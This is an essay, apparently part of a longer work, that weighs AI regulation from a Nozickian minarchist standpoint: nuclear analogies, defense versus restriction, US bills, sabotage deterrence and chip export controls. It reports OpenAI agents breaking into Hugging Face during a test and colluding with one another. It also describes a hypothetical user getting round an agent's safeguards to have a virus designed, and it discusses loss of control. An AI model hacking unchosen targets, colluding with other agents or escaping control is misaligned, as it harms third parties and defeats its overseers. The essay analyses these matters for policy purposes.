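No AI object in the table shares all of the bomb's features. Weights have peaceful uses, like a reactor, and can be copied, like design data, a combination nuclear law never had to deal with. The last column matters most to a follower of Nozick because it shows whether a disaster requires someone to choose to do wrong. Misuse of weights requires that choice, as misuse of plutonium does, but losing control of a large AI system is more like a reactor accident, which nobody needs to intend.

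### Is AI more like a bomb or like industry?

In early 2026 the US Department of War declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, objected that Anthropic's unelected chief executive was trying to decide how the military could use its tools. He also took the industry's own comparisons of AI to nuclear weapons literally. If a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, he argued, the government would have had every incentive to destroy that company.

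The economist Noah Smith agreed with him in the Noahpinion post *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*. Smith makes two separate arguments. The first is that a state must have a monopoly on force. If a private company's AI could defeat the army, the government could no longer make laws or defend anybody, so no state will tolerate such a company for long. A minarchist can see the point, because a minimal state has to be strong enough to protect its residents. But Nozick's reason for letting the dominant association forbid other people's methods is that they are risky, and being powerful does not by itself violate anyone's rights. The monopoly argument is also a reason for a government to take control of AI, which wouldn't necessarily make AI any safer.

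Smith's other argument concerns weapons in the hands of the public. He imagines Eric, a furious teenager who gets round an AI agent's safeguards and tells it to design a deadly virus, find a laboratory to make it and have a sample mailed to him. Smith says an older chatbot could at most have advised Eric, whereas an agent might carry out much of the plan itself. He notes that Americans may own guns but not nuclear bombs, and asks why AI agents, which he expects to become more dangerous than guns, need no license at all. He also says civilians can't own a tank with a working gun, but they can if they register it with the federal government. The law therefore already treats very dangerous weapons in more than one way.

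Smith acknowledges the main objection to his view, which is that people can commit mass murder with cars, yet the public may own them because the economy would collapse without them. He suspects the real reason nobody regulates AI agents as weapons is that nobody has yet used one for a terrible attack. Eric's story also points to a weakness in Smith's proposal, since someone has to make the virus, and laboratories are much easier to find than copies of a file. The closest equivalent to controlling plutonium might therefore be controlling what laboratories will make for strangers.

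Patel rejects the nuclear analogy. He thinks it would be crazy to expect private companies to be ideal guardians of superhuman AI, but he sees no reason to think the government would do better. He argues that a bomb does one thing, while AI is more like industrialization, which affected the whole economy. Industrialization also led to aerial bombing, chemical weapons and eventually the atomic bomb. Free societies responded by banning or regulating particular weapons, not by letting governments take over any factory they wanted. Patel would treat AI the same way and ban destructive uses, such as cyberattacks, that would also be crimes if a person committed them. The technology writer M.G. Siegler makes a similar point, asking what positive use a nuclear bomb has and saying that even the people who fear AI most accept that it has good uses.

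Patel's argument is a strong reply to anyone who wants to treat AI companies like private bomb makers, and it will appeal to libertarians because it blames the attacker. But the history he cites supports him less than it seems to. When industrial society produced the atomic bomb, Congress went beyond banning its use and took ownership of the plutonium, the plants that made it and, in effect, the ideas. Most of that went further than necessary, but some control of the ingredients has lasted because punishing a bomber afterward doesn't save the city. If AI ever made it similarly easy to kill millions of people, a ban on destructive uses would have the same weakness.

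Patel's second reason is that AI has several competing developers, so the government can buy elsewhere if one refuses its terms. He concedes that if a single firm gained a lead that let it take over the world, it would be unacceptable for that firm to be private. Competition addresses Thompson's worry about a company with a veto over the military, but it does nothing about Eric. It may even make him more dangerous, since a market with many sellers is more likely to contain a careless one. Patel predicts that within a year almost everyone will be able to train systems as good as today's best, and that some seller will then agree to help the government with mass surveillance. By the same reasoning, some seller might also serve a terrorist.

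Anthropic's own comparison is more modest. Patel quotes its safety plan as saying that for the most advanced systems, the right model "may be closer to nuclear energy or financial regulation" than to the present treatment of software. Libertarians criticize both kinds of regulation as readily as any other. When the journalist Derek Thompson asked Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, why the nuclear analogy didn't rule out private control of AI, Clark described years of work with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the federal agency in charge of nuclear warheads. The company and the agency tested Anthropic's models on nuclear technology so that Anthropic could avoid spreading dangerous knowledge. A minarchist could easily accept this, because the company took part voluntarily and the government was protecting secrets that are part of defense.

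### The three grounds and the models of late 2026

Developers now publish findings about the dangers of their own systems, which provide some evidence on whether the arguments for controlling nuclear weapons apply to AI. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety rules, a system reaches that level if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. The company says the released version refuses advanced cyber requests. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) reports that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors." But Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological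 weapons.

These findings don't make either model a bomb by Block and Block's test. A skilled operator can aim a cyberattack at one company, although malware sometimes spreads far beyond its target, as the NotPetya attack on Ukraine did in 2017. The operator can also use the same model to find and repair flaws in his own computers, which is clearly defensive. An engineered virus would fail the test because nobody can aim an epidemic, but the state could ban the virus on that ground without banning the model.

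An AI system is less likely to pass the test if it picks its own targets, because it resembles the missile that nobody can aim. In the Hugging Face incident, hundreds of agents attacked a company that no one at OpenAI had chosen. A single incident doesn't show that such systems can never be aimed, and a system may be far more predictable with its safeguards on. But a developer selling a cyberweapon that sometimes picks its own victims could hardly claim that it passes the test.

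The objection to standing threats gives even less support for restricting developers. A threat requires someone to make it, and a company that rents out a model threatens no one. The objection would apply to a government or firm that threatened to use AI to attack a country's power grid unless its demands were met. Anthropic's refusal to sell its services for certain uses was not such a threat, since declining to help the military isn't threatening to hurt it.

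That leaves risk, and the developers' findings are useful evidence about it. A company that classifies its own system as critically dangerous can't easily claim later that it didn't know. But the classification is the company's own category rather than a legal standard, and it covers only what the system can do. The risk also depends on whether someone can get a version without safeguards and wants to use it. A cyber finding is also weak evidence about extinction. The biological finding is closer to that danger, but the developer found that its model had not reached the threshold.

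For misuse, then, the risk is greatest where the nuclear analogy fits worst, with weights that someone could steal or publish. Requiring a firm to guard the weights of a Critical system would be like requiring a licensed plant to guard its plutonium, and most minarchists could accept it as a duty not to leave a dangerous thing where criminals can take it. Forbidding a firm to publish the weights is harder to justify, because a minarchist would have to explain why Nozick's protection for the man with the alarm plans should end when the plans could help a stranger shut down every bank in a country.

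The argument about loss of control doesn't depend on the analogy with bombs. OpenAI has found that Astra can break into well-defended computers, so it knows that the system would endanger other people if its containment failed. Nozick's rule about checking first therefore applies to OpenAI, as it does to the owner of a reactor.

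## May the state restrict AI development, or only build defenses?

A minarchist can believe that running a dangerous AI system wrongs the people it endangers and still want the state to protect the possible victims rather than restrict developers, for example by finding flaws in hospitals' software before attackers do. Free-market writers often recommend this approach. If the government pays for the work with taxes, however, it takes money from people who have endangered nobody, so the approach is less libertarian than it sounds.

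### Whom does each measure coerce?

The table lists seven kinds of measure, roughly in order of how much they interfere with developers.

| Measure | Whom it coerces | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening networks and hospitals | Taxpayers, or hospital owners if the state orders them to act | Pay for better security |
| Disease surveillance and vaccines | Taxpayers | Pay for monitoring, research and doses |
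| State testing of AI systems | Taxpayers, and developers if the law makes them hand systems over | Pay for experts, or give them access |
| Disclosure and audits | Developers | Publish safety plans, report accidents, let auditors in |
| Licensing | Developers | Wait for an official's permission |
| Limits on training | Developers of the largest or most capable systems | Stay below the limit |
| Moratorium | All developers of advanced AI | Stop |

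Only licensing, limits on training and a moratorium restrict development itself. A requirement to publish a safety plan, for example, doesn't limit what a developer may build.

Someone who counted every person the state coerces might rank the measures differently. If the United States spent $10 billion a year on protecting hospitals and tracking diseases, the average cost would be about $29 for each of its roughly 340 million residents. A limit on training might cost a handful of companies billions of dollars each and cost everyone else little at first. A utilitarian would compare the totals, but a follower of Nozick asks whether the person the state coerces is endangering anyone. The developer may be, so if the danger is real, it can be easier to justify closing a reckless laboratory than taxing people who endanger no one to pay for protection from it.

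Most minarchists accept taxes for an army. A strict minarchist here means someone who accepts taxes for the army, the police and the courts, but only to protect people against those who violate their rights. Strict minarchists would let the state hunt hackers, guard its own computers and warn the public about attacks. Paying for a hospital's security is harder to justify. The police don't buy locks for shops, and a hospital can likewise buy its own protection. But if thousands of hospitals use the same program, one repair protects them all, and no single hospital has much reason to pay for it. Finding flaws in such programs is a public good, like a missile shield, and it protects people against attackers. If the state instead ordered hospitals to improve their security at their own expense, it would coerce the likely victims.

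Disease surveillance, such as testing sewage for early signs of an outbreak, detects both natural viruses and those released on purpose. On the rights reading, the state may defend people only against the latter. It may still build a system good enough to catch deliberate attacks and let people benefit when it catches influenza. Nobody thinks a radar station is illegitimate because it picks up airliners as well as bombers. The state could likewise keep a vaccine factory ready for a biological attack, although a strict minarchist would want patients to pay for any doses it made against a natural disease.

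State testing of AI systems raises the fewest objections. Officials can study systems that anyone can buy, or that developers lend them, as Anthropic did with the agency in charge of nuclear warheads. Armies have long examined the weapons that enemies might use. The state coerces developers only if it makes them hand over unreleased systems.

### The case for defense alone

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls his version of the defensive approach "d/acc," for defensive acceleration. He wants people to speed up the technologies that help defenders more than attackers. Cleaner indoor air, for example, slows an airborne disease no matter where the disease came from. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, describe d/acc as a way to avoid a future in which AI development is closed, centralized and controlled by security officials. The approach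 requires no coercion as long as inventors and investors pursue it willingly.

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) points out in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that safety is roughly a public good, so the market supplies too little of it, and that Buterin has not explained how to make protecting everyone profitable. He suggests taxing AI companies for the harm they do and perhaps adding an "AI danger tax" for future harm. A follower of Nozick should prefer this to an ordinary tax because it falls on those who create the danger. But setting the rate would be as hard as setting the premium in Soares's scheme for paying people to bear a risk of extinction.

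Buterin would accept restrictions as well as defenses. In a January 2025 essay, he considered what governments could do if liability rules proved too weak, and favored an arrangement that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 percent or more for a year or two.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that policymakers should aim for resilience, which means making society better at absorbing harm and recovering from it. They criticize the alternative of restricting powerful AI to a few firms, because this requires more intrusive enforcement as training becomes cheaper and makes society depend on those firms, so that one failure can affect everybody. They add that developers often can't build safety into a model, because harm depends on context. An AI system asked to write a persuasive email has no information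 about whether it will be used for marketing or phishing, but email filters and web browsers can block the phishing later.

This argument will appeal to minarchists because it leaves the developer free and puts the protection where the attack happens. Defense works best against crimes that need many steps, since each step gives defenders a chance to intervene. It also requires time to adapt, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to have because they think AI will spread through the economy slowly, as electricity did. But slow adoption doesn't protect against an accident inside a laboratory. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before anyone could buy the research model that did most of the damage.

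The libertarian case against a moratorium rests on more than a preference for defense. In May 2026, Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* criticized a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders to stop building AI data centers until the country had strong safeguards. It recalls a nineteenth-century cartoon of a lineman's corpse burning in a tangle of electric wires, and presents it as fortunate that nobody banned electricity in 1889. It also argues that a moratorium would help America's rivals and that regulation can't keep pace with the technology. Its alternative comes from privacy activists such as Edward Snowden, who would rather build tools that governments can't abuse, such as encrypted messaging, than trust governments to behave. For AI, this would mean developers training their systems to respect liberty.

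The comparison with encryption is weak. People trust encryption because breaking it would mean solving precisely defined mathematical problems that experts have attacked for years without success. Reason describes the "black box" problem, in which people can't trace how an AI system reached a decision, yet proposes encoding humane values in such systems "at the deepest level." If developers could do that reliably, loss of control would be much less of a threat. The argument is more persuasive about government abuse, because a state that controls all the powerful AI would be hard for its citizens to resist.

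Another version of the defense-only case relies on existing laws. Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, argues that if an AI system commits fraud or hacks a network, the government should enforce the law against fraud or hacking. He would respond to the Hugging Face break-in by giving businesses and individuals better access to the latest defensive technology. This is close to what a strict minarchist wants, but American criminal law on hacking mostly covers intentional break-ins, and nobody at OpenAI meant to break into Hugging Face. Existing law would therefore catch a criminal who misuses an AI system more easily than a company that loses control of one.

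### Is destruction cheaper than defense?

Huemer thinks existential risk is a hard argument for libertarians to answer, and he doubts that either targeted restrictions or defenses will be enough. He observes that new technologies usually achieve larger effects at lower cost and that almost all of them can do harm as well as good. If the trend continues, he argues, one person will eventually be able to destroy everything cheaply, and at least one of the world's 8 billion people will want to.

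Huemer first considers controlling only the most dangerous technologies. He thinks this has worked so far because there are few of them, nuclear weapons above all. It may stop working when there are many, because nobody can foresee every way someone might try to destroy the world. Defenders face the same difficulty, and Huemer adds that defense usually costs more than attack. He recounts that when the Soviet Union was considering a system to shoot down American missiles during the Cold War, US defense secretary Robert McNamara replied that the United States would simply build more. A missile cost less than the means to stop it, so the Soviets gave up the idea.

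If a missile cost $10 million and stopping it cost $30 million, an attacker who spent $1 billion on 100 missiles would force the defender to spend $3 billion. That is ruinous when both sides have similar budgets, as the superpowers roughly did. It matters much less against a terrorist. Even if defense cost 1,000 times as much as attack, a government could answer a group that had $1 million by spending $1 billion. The defender's real difficulty is that he has to succeed every time. Suppose that n people attempt a catastrophe and that defenses stop each attempt with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

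1 − qⁿ

If attackers make 100 attempts and defenses have a 99 percent chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 percent. Raising the defenses' success rate to 99.9 percent would lower that chance to about 9.5 percent. Restrictions that kept the technology from most attackers, leaving only 10 attempts, would lower it to about 9.6 percent even with the weaker defenses. So cutting the number of attempts tenfold lowers the risk about as much as cutting the defenses' failure rate tenfold. Neither approach is better in general, and a state that can do a little of both may be safer than one that relies entirely on either.

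The formula also shows that Huemer's argument depends on treating any successful attack as final. Even when an attack succeeds, vaccines and well-stocked hospitals reduce the number of people it kills. If most attacks leave a civilization that can recover, defenders may fail many times and improve after each failure. Huemer's pessimism is justified only if technology makes it easy to kill everyone at once.

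The philosopher Nick Bostrom has developed this worry into the "vulnerable world hypothesis," which holds that if technology keeps advancing, people will eventually acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless policing and global government become much stronger. In his best-known example, nuclear bombs turn out to be easy for anyone to make. Nielsen considers the hypothesis an open question, and thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium. Carbon dioxide puts out most fires, so the inhabitants would hardly know what fire was. But magnesium burns in it, and once their chemists had learned enough, one of them could set the whole surface alight.

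Nobody on Nielsen's planet could have put fire on a list of forbidden technologies before discovering it, so his example is a problem for restriction as well as defense. But he points out that the danger depends on the surroundings as well as the laws of physics. For example, whether a germ can cause a pandemic depends on how well people's immune systems can fight it. People can change some of those surroundings, so a world that is vulnerable now need not stay that way.

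Several readers offered Huemer more optimistic arguments. One suggested that the harm a single person can do might grow no faster than civilization, so people might live on many planets by the time someone could destroy one. Huemer answered that humanity seems much closer to building such weapons than to settling other planets. Another reader thought a free market would find defenses faster than a government. Huemer replied that preventing extinction is a public good because it benefits everyone, and repeated that attackers have the advantage. A third reader proposed making sellers of dangerous technology liable for what their customers do, and predicted that gun makers facing such liability would set up the best background check system ever made almost overnight. Liability would use sellers' knowledge of their customers without having officials decide what can be sold. But it holds sellers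 responsible for their customers' crimes, which libertarians normally resist, and it doesn't work if the harm exceeds everything the seller owns.

Goldstein and Salib reply more systematically to this kind of pessimism in *Liberalism Forever*, arguing that markets and democracy can handle crises without radical new institutions. They compare today's worriers with Karl Marx, who saw real trends in early industrial society, including downward pressure on wages, and predicted a crisis. But voters and firms responded in ways he couldn't foresee. Goldstein and Salib also value democracy because voters don't need to know the best policy in advance, only to notice that things are going badly and replace the government.

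That reply works for mistakes that people survive. Huemer and Bostrom fear a mistake that leaves no voters alive to notice it, and the reply doesn't settle whether one will happen. A minarchist also can't use the whole argument, because the democracies that proved Marx wrong did so partly by breaking up monopolies and building welfare states.

If general AI systems become the easiest route to many different weapons, a government could watch a few large developers instead of every technology, which would make targeted restrictions more practical than Huemer expects. But this advantage lasts only while powerful systems are expensive to build, and that may not be long if Patel is right that a given level of ability becomes ten times cheaper every year. An early limit on training would then mainly give people time to build defenses, and its value would depend on how well they used that time.

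The strongest reason to doubt that defense is enough is the risk of losing control of an AI system. Email filters and vaccines work because defenders can study what attackers do and respond. A system much more capable than its opponents might find a way around each defense before anyone repaired it. Defenders could use their own AI systems, but systems trained in similar ways may share the same faults. OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face partly because they were inclined to help one another. Nobody has shown that defense would fail against such a system, but testing defenses against it would be unsafe. The people who control the laboratory are the main line of defense against this danger, and any rule about what they may run restricts AI development.

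### Preparing to regulate without regulating yet

Winter and Bullock recommend a position between defense alone and early restriction. They think AI might bring changes as large as those of the Industrial Revolution within ten years, that nobody knows what form they will take, and that governments need years to learn to regulate well. They therefore want governments to gather information, hire experts and test systems now, but to leave most development alone until there is good reason to act.

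They have two main arguments against acting earlier. One is that restrictions also lead to deaths. They think that excessive regulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution, and that advanced AI might prevent a war or a pandemic. The other is that lawmakers are bad at predicting technology. California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run for its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million.

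Winter and Bullock prefer rules that take effect only after a specific event, such as a test that finds a dangerous ability. Such a rule suits a minarchist much better than a spending threshold. Under Nozick's principle, a developer has to check his safeguards if he knows the system would endanger others without them, and the cost of training is a poor indicator of that danger.

They also want developers to report to the government. Under an earlier federal proposal, about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. That is a very light burden, but side constraints apply to small violations too. The state needs grounds to demand the information, but it may need the information to find out whether it has those grounds.

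Police face a similar problem, and to get a search warrant they must show a judge probable cause to expect evidence of a crime, but they don't have to prove anyone's guilt. A strict minarchist could apply this standard to AI. After the Hugging Face break-in, a court could order OpenAI to open its records. A company that had reported no accidents and whose systems showed no dangerous abilities could keep its records private. But the first sign of trouble might be the catastrophe itself. Someone who finds that unacceptable has to treat the most capable systems as suspicious in themselves. The developers' own findings about these systems now give that view some support.

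Winter and Bullock also support protection for employees who warn the government about dangers. Without it, an employer could fire them or sue them for breaking a promise of secrecy. Courts in a minimal state enforce contracts, but without any new law they could refuse to enforce a promise to hide a danger to other people, just as they could refuse to enforce a promise to hide a planned robbery. Forbidding the company to fire employees for such warnings is a larger step, since libertarians usually think that either side may end a job unless they have agreed otherwise.

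Taxpayers would bear most of the cost. Winter and Bullock would have governments spend "almost unlimited" money on preparation, and they argue that a measure with a 95 percent chance of being useless would still be worth paying for. This resembles Judge Warren's argument for stopping the hydrogen bomb article, because both treat almost any burden as small when the danger is large enough. A minarchist could accept government testers and secure channels for warnings, which are fairly cheap, but not the principle that the budget should be almost unlimited.

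They admit that officials with new powers may look for reasons to use them, so they leave out broader emergency powers, although they can imagine disasters that would require such powers. They cite the Department of War's attempt to punish Anthropic by cutting it off from military suppliers, the kind of order a real emergency might call for. According to Reason, a federal judge ruled for Anthropic and called the department's conduct "Orwellian."

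### Promises, laws and bills

The United States has no comprehensive AI law. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported in December 2026 that a state legislator and a privacy advocate doubted Congress would pass one within a year. The federal government has relied on promises instead. In September, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee the results.

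The accord is voluntary, so even an anarcho-capitalist could accept it. It is also easy to ignore. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor or single testing method. A minimal state could still punish a company that lied to customers or investors about passing an audit, because that would be fraud. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the signers as saying that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

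California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already require frontier developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes. Winter and Bullock point out that the leading companies were already producing similar documents voluntarily. SB 53 also protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers, but only those whose job is to assess or manage such risks. Neither law mainly restricts what developers may build. A strict minarchist would still object that the laws cover large developers whether or not the state has reason to suspect their systems. That objection is much weaker if those developers have themselves reported that their systems are dangerous.

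Other states have failed to pass such laws. Utah's HB 286 would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), it died in the state senate after the Trump administration declared itself "categorically opposed." Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to try again and is considering compulsory audits. He has to decide how to stop companies from choosing lenient auditors, the problem Weil raised about letting developers hire their own referees. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, asks what an audit would measure. For a minarchist, an audit without a clear standard is worse than a report, because it gives the auditor power over a developer who doesn't know how to pass.

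Members of Congress have proposed much more, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the main bills. The AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the firms that operate or develop them. Both bills fit the minimal state well, since they give victims such as the owners of Hugging Face a clear right to compensation and restrict nobody in advance.

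The FRONTIER Act would require audits and incident reports from developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would also let the secretary of commerce suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk." This power is closer to ordinary self-defense than any other proposed power over developers, because it depends on a specific, imminent danger. Even Fegley and Dominiak, who reject bans on possessing weapons, allow force against an imminent attack. A strict minarchist would want a court to review the order quickly, since the secretary might be wrong or retaliating for political reasons.

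Representative Ted Lieu's planned AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems, and would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown when a system caused certain catastrophic incidents. A minarchist would judge these two parts separately. Stopping a system that is hurting people is plainly defense. Requiring a working switch beforehand is like requiring brakes on a car, and is reasonable for systems that could endanger strangers but not for every program.

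The table shows how these measures fare under the strict minarchist's test. The verdicts assume that he accepts taxes for defense.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Could a strict minarchist accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | Yes |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Passed | Only for systems that the state has reason to think dangerous |
| Federal help with cyber defense | Proposed | Yes, for shared defenses against attackers |
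| AI Agent Accountability Act and CLAIM Act | Proposed | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, audits and reports | Proposed | Only for systems that the state has reason to think dangerous |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | Proposed | Yes, if a court can review them |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Planned | Yes for shutdowns, and for switches on dangerous systems |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Proposed | Not as written |

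The last of these, proposed by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, goes furthest. It would permanently ban "artificial superintelligence" and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), violators could face up to 20 years in prison, similar to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and courts could dissolve companies that broke the law.

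Parts of the definition describe real dangers, such as the ability to overthrow a government or resist being switched off. But the bill would also cover a system that matched or exceeded human thinking across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so, even though intelligence alone violates nobody's rights. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) adds that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The bill's criteria include speeding up AI research and getting into secure computers without permission. If meeting any one of them were enough, the ban would apply to existing products as well as future ones. Adam Thierer and Nicholas Thielman call the result "AI authoritarianism" in the title of their R Street Institute commentary, and object that it means comprehensive government control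 of advanced computing.

Some people who want strong regulation also oppose the bill. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023 and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, but his *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) rejects a permanent ban by one country alone. An interviewer in Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab* accepts strict controls on nuclear weapons but says anyone who would restrict more intelligent software must first prove it is dangerous, because the danger isn't as obvious as a bomb's.

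A pause has one advantage over licensing on Nozick's theory, because it stops everyone, whereas a licensing office chooses who may continue. Nozick denies that anyone is entitled to make that choice when activities are too dangerous only in combination. To use this argument, the state would have to show that the developers' combined risk is too great, and end the pause when the risk fell. The Sanders-Casar pause would instead end once a department had opened and written its rules. Until then, no office would review a developer's evidence that his system was safe, however strong.

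## What may the state do about AI built abroad?

A pause like the one Sanders and Casar propose would stop American developers but not a laboratory in Beijing, and an AI system that escaped from that laboratory could kill Americans too. Although armies exist to protect people from foreign dangers, Nozick's theory doesn't give the state more latitude abroad than at home, because it holds that all people have rights, whatever their citizenship. A group of neighbors may not burn down a workshop in the next valley merely because its owner is a stranger. The state's means do differ abroad, since a judge can order an American company to open its records but can't do that in China. There the state has to rely on spying, persuasion or force.

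### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out the best-known plan for dealing with foreign projects in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They argue that a country racing to build it would endanger its rivals, because it could dominate them if it kept control of the system, and everyone might die if it lost control. Its rivals would therefore sabotage the project early, and a government that foresaw this would hold back.

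They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes relations between the AI powers, because data centers are hard to protect. Nobody can yet defend an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles, and an underground one could take three to five times as long to build and cost several hundred billion dollars.

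Whether a libertarian can accept the threat of sabotage depends on the danger it is meant to prevent. A laboratory that may lose control of its system is like Nozick's country with the roulette wheel, which its neighbor may attack. A government that wants superintelligence in order to be stronger than its rivals is like a country that is only arming, which others may not attack without good evidence that it plans a conquest. So a minarchist can accept sabotage to prevent a loss of control, but not to keep a rival from growing stronger without such evidence, which is probably the aim governments care about most.

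The standard of evidence is also a problem. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect sabotage "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk." That may predict how rivals will behave, but it would be a bad rule for when sabotage is permissible, because a frightened government could believe this of almost any project. Nozick's requirement to check from the best feasible position applies to saboteurs too, and they can learn little about a project from abroad. Hendrycks and colleagues partly meet this objection by recommending inspections, which would help rivals distinguish a dangerous project from a data center that runs consumer products.

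Sabotage can also hurt people who have nothing to do with the project. The table follows the escalation ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Its last column gives a strict minarchist's likely verdict when the project really is about to endanger everyone.

| Step | Example | Who else might suffer | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading the developers' messages | People whose private messages the spies see | Yes, with good grounds for suspicion |
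| Covert sabotage | Making a training run fail | Other customers of the same data center | Yes |
| Open cyberattack | Disabling the cooling system or a nearby power plant | Homes and hospitals that use the plant | Yes for the cooling, rarely for the plant |
| Physical attack | Firing a missile at the data center | Cleaners, guards and people living nearby | Only as a last resort, if at all |
| Wider hostilities | Threatening targets unrelated to AI | Anyone | No |

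The lower steps do better than nuclear deterrence by Rothbard's test, because saboteurs can aim at a machine. Hendrycks and colleagues also want large data centers built far from cities, as missile silos were. But threatening wider hostilities has the same fault as threatening to destroy an enemy's cities. A physical attack on a nuclear power could also start a war that kills the people the state is supposed to protect.

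More awkwardly for a minarchist, if the United States may sabotage a reckless Chinese training run, China may sabotage a reckless American one. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree not to fortify their data centers, on the model of the 1972 treaty that limited defenses against missiles. By signing, the American government would promise a foreign power not to protect its own citizens' property. It could justify that promise for a project that nobody has a right to run, but the promise would also expose careful firms.

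### When does selling a chip help an aggressor?

The second part of the strategy is to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and small hostile states. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat the best AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would apply for a license that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. The chips could also detect that someone had smuggled them abroad and shut down. For model weights, they recommend enough security to stop terrorists and disloyal employees. Keeping out the best foreign spy agencies could take years and would drive away the Chinese researchers American laboratories depend on.

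Existing American export controls mainly target China. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get under license. A rule that took effect on November 19 extends the controls to computing power that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

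An export control is aimed at foreigners, but it first coerces the domestic seller. He has attacked nobody, so a libertarian has to ask when his sale contributes to someone else's aggression. A firm that sold chips to a military unit it knew was preparing to shut down American hospitals would share the guilt, as would a shopkeeper who sold a knife to a customer he knew was planning a murder. Selling the same chips to a weather service is ordinary trade, even though a government might someday seize them.

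The new rule uses a test that sounds similar. A seller needs a license if he has "knowledge" of a forbidden use, which, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains, includes being aware that such a use is highly probable. That is a sensible standard for the shopkeeper too, since he shouldn't escape blame by avoiding the facts. But the rule concerns knowledge of a different fact. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the seller needs a license if he knows that a data center will give companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power, equivalent to roughly 760 H200 chips. This applies even if he is sure that the customer will use it only for something harmless, such as translating novels.

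Defenders of the rule can reply that the Chinese government can take what it wants from Chinese companies, so no seller knows how its chips will be used. This is a good reason to be suspicious of large sales, and a minarchist who accepts licensing for plutonium might accept it for chips. But this reasoning makes every company in a country a likely accomplice of its government, and libertarians would reject it if another country applied it to them. If the worry is loss of control, the customer's nationality is the wrong test. A laboratory that ignores its own safety warnings is as dangerous in California as in Shanghai, yet American laboratories may buy all the chips they can afford.

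The rule also applies to people outside the United States who already own their chips. A foreign data center needs Washington's permission before it starts renting that much computing power to a Chinese company. A chip maker could put such a condition in its sales contracts, and the courts of a minimal state would enforce it, but the government isn't a party to the sale. The government's legal authority to impose the rule is also unclear. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency responsible had earlier advised that providing computing power fell outside its rules, and had supported a bill to extend its powers.

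### The race argument

The third part of the strategy is competition. Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make advanced chips at home, with subsidies if necessary, because nearly all such chips come from Taiwan, and many analysts see at least a one-in-ten chance that China will invade Taiwan within a decade. A minarchist could let the army buy the chips it needs, but a subsidy for a whole industry is harder to justify as defense. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose making immigration easier for AI scientists, which should please most libertarians because it coerces nobody.

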